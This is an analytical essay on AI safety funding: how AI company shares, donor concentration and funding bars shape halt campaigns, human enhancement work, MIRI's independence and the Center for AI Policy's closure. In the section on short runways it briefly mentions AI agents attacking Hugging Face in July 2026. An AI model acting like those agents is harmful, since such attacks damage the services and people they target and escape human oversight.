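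Before Anthropic's listing, some well-known people in AI safety had openly turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning, spoke to the crowd.

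This split could move the new money towards halt campaigns or away from them. Employees who feel insulted may give to researchers who are happy to work with them, which is the kind of reaction Scott Alexander feared. Others may come to agree with Coxon. Someone who leaves over safety and keeps some shares has money to give and no job at the company to protect. No such person is known to have made a large gift to a halt organisation yet, but most staff can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring.

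AI workers' giving so far is encouraging mainly to people who care about animals. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, reported that an interview on a popular technology podcast had led to $40 million in donations for chickens, pigs and other farmed animals. Few foundations would call this a fashionable cause, so AI workers will evidently support unusual causes when somebody makes a good case. But unlike farmed animal welfare, a campaign to halt AI would threaten their employers.

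Some of the pressure on Anthropic employees who fund a halt campaign will come from colleagues. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that large personal stakes could influence how Anthropic's staff approach safety decisions, because the share price will react to a cautious choice that hurts profits. An employee who funded a halt campaign would be risking the value of colleagues' shares as well as their own. Donor-advised funds can keep a donor's name private, which might ease the pressure.

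### What happens to the money if AI shares fall?

A donor who has $1 billion in AI shares and wants a halt has an awkward investment. If governments stopped the companies from developing better models, the shares might lose 80 percent of their value, leaving $200 million. The donor can avoid this by selling some of the shares beforehand, but would then gain less if the companies kept growing. Ignoring tax and interest, the choice looks like this:

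| Shares sold beforehand | Left after an 80 percent fall | Left if the shares double |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Half | $600 million | $1.5 billion |
| All | $1 billion | $1 billion |

There is a case for funding a campaign to halt AI development with shares in AI companies, a strategy philanthropists call mission hedging. The shares do best when AI is advancing quickly, which is when the campaign most needs money. They would collapse if the campaign won, but a halt advocate might reasonably accept being poorer in a future where nobody is building superintelligence.

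But the share price would start to fall well before a halt, as soon as investors thought one was becoming likely. Suppose the shares would be worth $1 billion without a halt and $200 million after one. If investors put the chance of a halt at 25 percent, the shares' value would drop to about 0.75 × $1 billion + 0.25 × $200 million, or $800 million. At 50 percent it would be $600 million. The campaign would then have lost 40 percent of its money when the vote was closest and its opponents were spending most. It would also need money after winning, to defend a treaty against companies and governments that wanted to end it.

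The shares could also crash for reasons unrelated to a campaign. Austin Chen, a cofounder of the donation site Manifund, asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. The question appears in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list Chen wrote for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026, with comments from about five people. One commenter, who was generally optimistic about the companies, reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 percent and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

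If the chance of a crash is 10 percent, a donor with $1 billion in shares has an expected loss of $80 million from a crash. To offset that, the shares would have to rise by about 9 percent over the two years if there is no crash, and plenty of investors expect more than that. So a donor who wants only to maximise the money available for charity may well keep the shares. A donor funding a campaign for a halt has a stronger reason to sell, because each step towards success would make a crash more likely.

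Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also "pretty leveraged into AI", in which case a crash would hurt the largest safety donors as well as the companies' employees. One commenter thought this might not matter, since money for AI safety would be much less valuable if AI had slowed down. That is plausible if the whole industry stalls. Chen gave a worse example, in which the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's chatbot. Donors who held Anthropic shares would then lose most of their money while other companies continued to develop AI.

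Stan noticed the same dependence in outside scrutiny of AI companies. Coefficient Giving funds some of this scrutiny through its grant to Redwood Research. If future grants of that kind come from AI fortunes, how closely outsiders can examine the companies will depend on the companies' share prices.

Donors need time to protect their money from a fall in AI shares. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most of the rest is locked up for as long as 180 days, and the founders may have to wait a year. After that, an employee can move shares into a donor-advised fund, have the fund sell them, and choose a charity later. The money is then safe from a fall in AI shares, but it may stay in the fund indefinitely because American law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year. A cash grant protects the recipient sooner.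 For example, a fall in Anthropic's shares won't reduce MIRI's reserves unless MIRI has invested in those shares.

Tuna and Berger say they want to spend faster. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz try to remind themselves that uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction. Berger has said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly for this reason. Neither mentioned the risk of a crash, but giving the money away sooner would leave less of it exposed to one.

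A donor's willingness to give matters far more to halt organisations than the share price. The $200 million left after an 80 percent fall would still cover their spending, narrowly counted, for almost 24 years. A crash would hurt them mostly by increasing competition for donations, which is probably how Good Ventures' cuts in 2024 hurt PauseAI US. If every AI fortune shrank at once, research groups with budgets many times larger would appeal to the same few donors.

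## How does the supply of money decide which bets pessimists can pursue?

Someone who thinks halting AI development is the best plan can still sensibly take a job at an AI company, because the company will pay a salary and a campaign may not. Halt advocacy and human enhancement both depend on a few donors, and a group without savings can close before its strategy has had time to work. Funders rarely explain whether they turned a group down over its demands, its staff or their own lack of money, so it is hard to estimate how many good projects are lost this way.

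### What a higher funding bar does

In 2024, Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd estimates that groups it wouldn't fund had access to about a quarter of the money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that year's SFF round.

Suppose an ordinary funder makes any grant that does at least 1 unit of good per dollar. The table shows what happens to three projects as that minimum rises.

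| Good per dollar | Bar of 1 | Bar of 1.5 | Bar of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Funded | Refused | Refused |
| 2 | Funded | Funded | Refused |
| 4 | Funded | Funded | Funded |

A donor whose bar is 1.5 would fund a campaign worth 2 units of good per dollar, but a donor whose bar is 3 would not. A research project worth 1.2 gets funded because its researchers can apply to the richer donor, whose bar is 1. Moving a dollar from the research to the campaign would do two thirds more good, but the richer donor won't pay for the campaign and the poorer one has better uses for its money. Todd thought such gaps were a good opportunity for other donors.

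The example assumes everyone agrees on what the campaign is worth. A funder who expects the campaign to backfire would give it a negative value and reject it however low the funding bar. Todd's estimate also covered many groups unrelated to a halt, such as those doing outreach to high schools.

He pointed out that Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and suggested that smaller donors find the promising ones and refer them to Open Philanthropy for expansion. PauseAI, at about $200,000 a year, was the right size for this. But the plan works only if the large funder is willing to take over the funding, so a group campaigning to halt AI development might have to keep relying on small donors however well it did.

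Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate of the bar. SFF's share of the money has probably shrunk. It gave $35 million in 2025, about 8 percent of the combined total that it and Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety and related work. For 2026, it planned to give at most $40 million, while Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion. But the amount SFF gives matters more to a small group than its share does, and that amount rose by about three quarters from 2024 to 2025. If Coefficient Giving's growth means research groups need less from SFF, SFF's bar for other applicants may have fallen.

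Good Ventures has also relaxed some of its limits, and new AI wealth could change the funding situation entirely. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, or by about now. They covered MIRI's gap, but PauseAI was still seeking a few hundred thousand dollars in mid-2026.

### Who pays for each bet?

A pessimist who bets on working inside an AI lab needs only one lab to hire them. AI companies have also paid for some research elsewhere. The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023, had over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. That is more than a year's spending on halt advocacy, narrowly defined, but it was a minor project for companies of this size. Technical researchers outside the companies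 can also apply to Coefficient Giving, which gave $160 million to Resolution alone.

Enhancement has far fewer donors. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which in 2025 recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company working on growing human eggs from stem cells. If a laboratory could make eggs in large numbers, parents would have many more embryos to choose among. Some recommenders disowned the grant, but $108,000 of it came from SFF's artificial averaging recommender, which suggests that more than one recommender supported the company. SFF listed the grant's purpose only as general support and didn't say whether it was related to AI.

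In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement, arguing that greater intelligence would help people keep pace with AI. The fund can invest in companies as well as make grants. This suits enhancement better than campaigning, because a campaign group such as PauseAI has no shares to buy.

Coefficient Giving has paid for some of the same biology for other reasons. In 2019, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2.5 million over five years for Katsuhiko Hayashi's work at Kyushu University on turning stem cells into eggs in mice. It hoped this would eventually help people with fertility problems and reduce disorders such as heart disease and depression. It later recommended another $2.5 million for Hayashi, by then at Osaka University, and $4 million for Mitinori Saitou at Kyoto University, to extend such work to monkeys and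 humans. It also spent $225,000 on a workshop, according to Open Philanthropy's *National Academy of Sciences — Gametogenesis Workshop* (2022).

These four grants total about $9.2 million, far more than SFF gave Ovelle. Good Ventures' *Osaka University — Reproductive Biology Research* (2024) dates the Osaka grant to January 2024 and lists the amount as $250,000 in one place and $2.5 million in another, perhaps because the smaller figure was a first payment. Open Philanthropy filed the university grants under human health, and Coefficient Giving is not known to have funded enhancement as a response to AI. Someone who wants to make the enhancement bet could benefit from this money but would have to present the work as medicine.

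The table compares the sources of money. The sums cover different periods, so they show only rough differences in scale.

| Bet | Who pays | Known sums |
|---|---|---|
| Inside-lab work | AI companies | No public total |
| Technical research outside the companies | Coefficient Giving, other donors and AI companies | $160 million for Resolution; over $10 million in the AI Safety Fund |
| Halt advocacy | A few large donors and many small ones | About $8.4 million a year, narrowly counted |
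| Enhancement as a response to AI | SFF and a few others | $2 million to $4 million planned for 2026 |
| Related reproductive biology | Open Philanthropy, for health reasons | About $9.2 million since 2019 |

Some pessimists want to pursue both the halt and enhancement bets. On Manifund, the Berkeley Genomics Project told donors that alignment was probably far too difficult for the current generation, so the only hope was to delay powerful AI until humans could solve it. In *New cause area*, TsviBT (2026) agreed that a pause was the top priority but argued that the world would still need a way out eventually. TsviBT had spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and became a recommender for SFF's enhancement round.

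The usual objection is that children take too long to grow up. TsviBT replied that nobody can be very sure when superintelligence will arrive, and that having much smarter people in 40 years instead of 50 could cut existential risk by about a percentage point. That would be true if, for example, there were a 5 percent chance that the extra decade mattered and a 20 percent chance that smarter people would then prevent a catastrophe (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). But 40 years is a very long time when Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of AI agents within months, so the case depends heavily on a halt or a lot of luck.

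A funder can also lose goodwill by supporting enhancement. One reader told TsviBT that discussing anything close to eugenics would drive people away from effective altruism and damage its work in poor countries. TsviBT answered that parents could choose enhancement without racism or coercion, and that the subject was less taboo than people assumed. A cautious funder might avoid enhancement even if it found that answer convincing.

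### One person's choice

Suppose someone who expects alignment to fail thinks a year of halt work would do 3 units of good and a year of safety work at an AI company would do 1. They have a 20 percent chance of finding a donor to fund the halt work and a 90 percent chance of getting the company job. The expected value is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the halt work and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the company job, so they pursue the company job even though they think halt work would do three times as much good.

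They would switch careers once the chance of funding passed 30 percent, because 0.3 × 3 is also 0.9. Raising the chance from 20 to 29 percent would not make them switch, but raising it to 31 percent would. A funder that offers slightly more money might therefore see no new applicants and wrongly conclude that nobody wants to do the work.

People also differ in how strongly they prefer halt work. The next table keeps the chance of a company job at 90 percent and shows how strong the preference for halt work has to be for someone to pursue it.

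| Chance of funding for halt work | How many times as valuable halt work must seem |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1 |

When money is scarce, only people with very strong views will think joining a campaign is worth the risk. Outsiders may then conclude from the campaign's staff that only extremists want a halt, even though many people with milder versions of the same view have taken other jobs.

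But most people can try one option and then the other. If the person can seek campaign money first and apply to the company only if that fails, the plan is worth 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.32, which is more than going straight to the company. Trying the campaign first is better unless failing would cut their later chance of a company job below 37.5 percent. Applying for a grant probably wouldn't lower it that much, but a year of protesting outside the company's offices might.

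A lack of money is most likely to stop people from campaigning to halt AI development if they need an income now or would damage professional relationships by trying. Not everyone else will go to work for an AI company, because someone who thinks safety work there does harm, perhaps by making the company look responsible, would rather volunteer for a campaign or work on something unrelated.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

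The Center for AI Policy is the clearest case of a group in this area closing because donors stopped funding it. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, sought compulsory audits of the most advanced AI systems and a government office that could block unsafe ones, rather than a halt. He thought a moratorium would probably do more to prevent extinction, but he couldn't see how to get one. His proposed law would at least have required officials to learn who owned the chips and data centres, so that they could impose a pause quickly if they wanted to.

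In 2024 he found it easy to raise money. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, and he estimated that recruiting an employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising a year's salary for that person took one hour. The group reached ten staff in January 2025. Its funding then fell by more than half, and by May it had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month.

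Green-Lowe had asked for money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang, and got none. He said that none had given specific criticism. They had told him that other grants looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective route to AI safety, or that third parties had advised against funding his group. MIRI wants a halt and also gave nothing, so sympathy for strong measures was evidently not enough to secure a grant.

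Donations didn't arrive in time. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue, Kraus announced that the group was closing after two years for lack of funding, though new donors might still revive it.

The group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, and said he had never expected to pass his own law in a particular year. He wanted staffers to know the plan and trust the people behind it before some disaster made Congress act. The strategy is reasonable, but a donor has almost no way to tell whether it is working until a disaster comes.

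Green-Lowe thought the AI governance field had its priorities backwards. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that it had three researchers for every advocate. He thought researchers had already done most of the groundwork, and that good policy ideas don't spread or become law without people to promote them. A more recent essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, puts the American ratio at about 3.6 to one. These are counts of people, so they don't show how much money each side gets. The right ratio isn't obvious either, since many advocates can work on a single good proposal, but they can waste all their time if the proposal is bad.

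His own group's history fits the argument only partly. In April 2025 it revised its proposed law to appeal more to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on officials. Donors had funded the tougher version but wouldn't fund the milder one, so dislike of strong demands can't be the main reason the money stopped. Some donors had lost faith in politics, and others may have lost faith in the group. It had hired quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and much of the founding team had left early.

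Green-Lowe also mentioned that SFF had announced limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Such limits would hurt any lobbying organisation, whatever policies it sought. They may explain the later forum claim that SFF had blocked money for advocacy, though the two descriptions don't match exactly.

### How savings made MIRI independent

MIRI could change direction without first persuading funders. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had spared it the need for fundraisers (MIRI, 2025). A large funder that disapproved could decline to give more, but it couldn't stop MIRI from spending what it already had.

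Few AI safety groups have this freedom. Todd said that organisations Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 percent of their money from it. Suppose one of them spends $1 million a year, has six months' spending saved, and loses its main donor after endorsing a halt. Its $500,000 of savings would cover the $800,000 annual gap for seven and a half months. With two years' spending saved, MIRI's target, it would have two and a half years to find new donors.

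The conditions on the money matter too. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI general support, which MIRI could spend as it chose. If some of the 2020 grant was still unspent when MIRI began to change course, Open Philanthropy may have helped pay for the early part of a campaign it never chose to fund. MIRI would have found it much harder to use a grant for a named research project this way.

A new group can't easily copy MIRI, because MIRI's largest windfall came from a cryptocurrency boom and it had been attracting loyal supporters for two decades. Savings can sustain bad strategies as well as good ones, since an organisation that doesn't need to convince donors can pursue a mistaken strategy for longer. By late 2025 even MIRI had only enough savings for about 15 months of projected spending, and it had to find out whether anyone would fund its new strategy.

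### What a short runway does to a campaign

A group with only enough money for a short time may close before the opportunity it was preparing for comes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of an event that makes governments take a halt seriously. A campaign with one year of money has a 20 percent chance of still operating when the event happens. With three years of money the chance is 49 percent, and with five years it is 67 percent.

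Something like this happened to the Center for AI Policy, which ran low on money about 14 months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Members of Congress introduced bills within two days of hearing about the attack. At its old rate of spending, the group would have needed about $1.9 million to keep going until then. Its staff had been preparing for such a moment, though nobody knows whether they could have improved the bills. Green-Lowe thought that campaigners had wasted an earlier opening, in the spring of 2023, because they had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote it.

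Grants also arrive slowly. In May 2025 Green-Lowe expected an answer from the Future of Life Institute in June and any SFF money in September or October. A group with one month of savings can't wait that long for either. He had already encouraged his staff to look for other jobs, and he warned donors that he would have to replace some of them even if the money came. The group was therefore losing much of what a donor would have been trying to save, such as personal contacts in Congress, before it closed.

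Cutting the budget wouldn't have helped much. The group had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and it spent almost all its money on staff. It had offered lower salaries in 2024, but the candidates who applied tended to have serious problems.

A shortage of money also affects what a group asks for. Green-Lowe chose to ask for audits because talk of a ban or pause produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He was thinking about Congress, but a group that needs a new grant every year has the same reason to be moderate. A moderate group can report meetings and edited bills within months, while a campaign for a treaty may have nothing comparable to show for years.

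*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a related complaint, that funders treat repeating an argument as redundant even though repetition is how people come to believe it. If that is right, a campaign that keeps giving officials the same alarming message will find it harder to get grants than a group with a new paper every few months. The paper also says that many organisations censor themselves.

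But the need for money can also make a group more confrontational. A group that depends on small donors has to get noticed, and protests and harsh language can help with that, as some people think they have for PauseAI US. Poor groups may therefore become either milder or angrier, depending on who is likely to fund them. MIRI has several years of money in hand, so it can choose its own approach.

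### Are the groups short of money or just weak?

Some groups lack money because they aren't very good. When eight informed donors turn down the same organisation, they may know something outsiders don't. Donors have little reason to publish criticism of a group's staff, so they would probably stay silent even if they had strong objections.

Eight refusals are stronger evidence that a group is weak if each donor judged it independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor would turn down a weak group 90 percent of the time and a strong one 60 percent of the time, and that the group was equally likely to be weak or strong. Eight independent refusals would make it 96 percent likely that the group was weak. But some of Green-Lowe's donors had relied on third parties. If the eight refusals came from only two independent judgements, the chance would be 69 percent, and a ninth donor would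 have good reason to evaluate the group themselves.

Another objection is that campaigns can run on volunteers. PauseAI's national groups show how much unpaid people can do, and a movement that needs salaries for everything may not have much public support. But relying on volunteers is risky. The Center for AI Policy began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and much of that team left shortly after it made its first few professional hires. Volunteers can march, write letters and visit their own representatives, but it is much harder to find people who will draft legislation and meet the same congressional staff every few months without pay.

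Growing fast is also risky. Money was easy to raise in 2024, so the Center for AI Policy hired people as quickly as Green-Lowe could find them, which left it with a large wage bill when donors changed their minds. A volunteer movement that suddenly hired dozens of organisers might also lose the people who had been doing those jobs for free. Green-Lowe thought a national movement would need many thousands of volunteers and several rounds of slow recruitment, because people rarely persuade their friends to join until they have been involved for some months. More money for organisers would not remove that delay. A campaign may therefore gain more from modest funding over three years than from the same sum all at once.

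The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provides some evidence on who is short of money. After its main grants, it publishes a list of what its recommenders would fund with more money, most recently in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). A halt group near the top of such a list would probably be good enough to fund but have missed out because the budget was too small. One that applied but is missing from the list has probably failed to convince any recommender. Todd warned that the 2024 list wasn't very reliable, because the recommenders had put less effort into it.

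A funder could learn more by showing its evaluators two versions of one application that differ only in their main demand, which would be a halt in one and compulsory testing in the other. Much lower scores for the halt version would mean the demand was the problem, while low scores for both would mean it was the team. A slower test would be to pick five groups at random from ten that had narrowly missed out on funding, fund them for two years, and compare them with the other five. Ten groups are too few to prove much about the effect of funding on legislation, but the comparison might show whether money helps an organisation keep its staff and attract members.

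SFF's enhancement round comes close to testing whether a neglected cause is short of money or short of good projects, because it gives the cause its own budget and evaluators. If the evaluators recommend much more than $4 million, enhancement was probably short of money, whereas it was short of good projects if they can't find $2 million worth that they like. Good projects can be scarce even in a generous year, as may have happened in 2025, when SFF's Fairness Track recommended less than expected. A donor could test halt advocacy the same way by setting aside $2 million for it and seeing how much the evaluators chose to spend.
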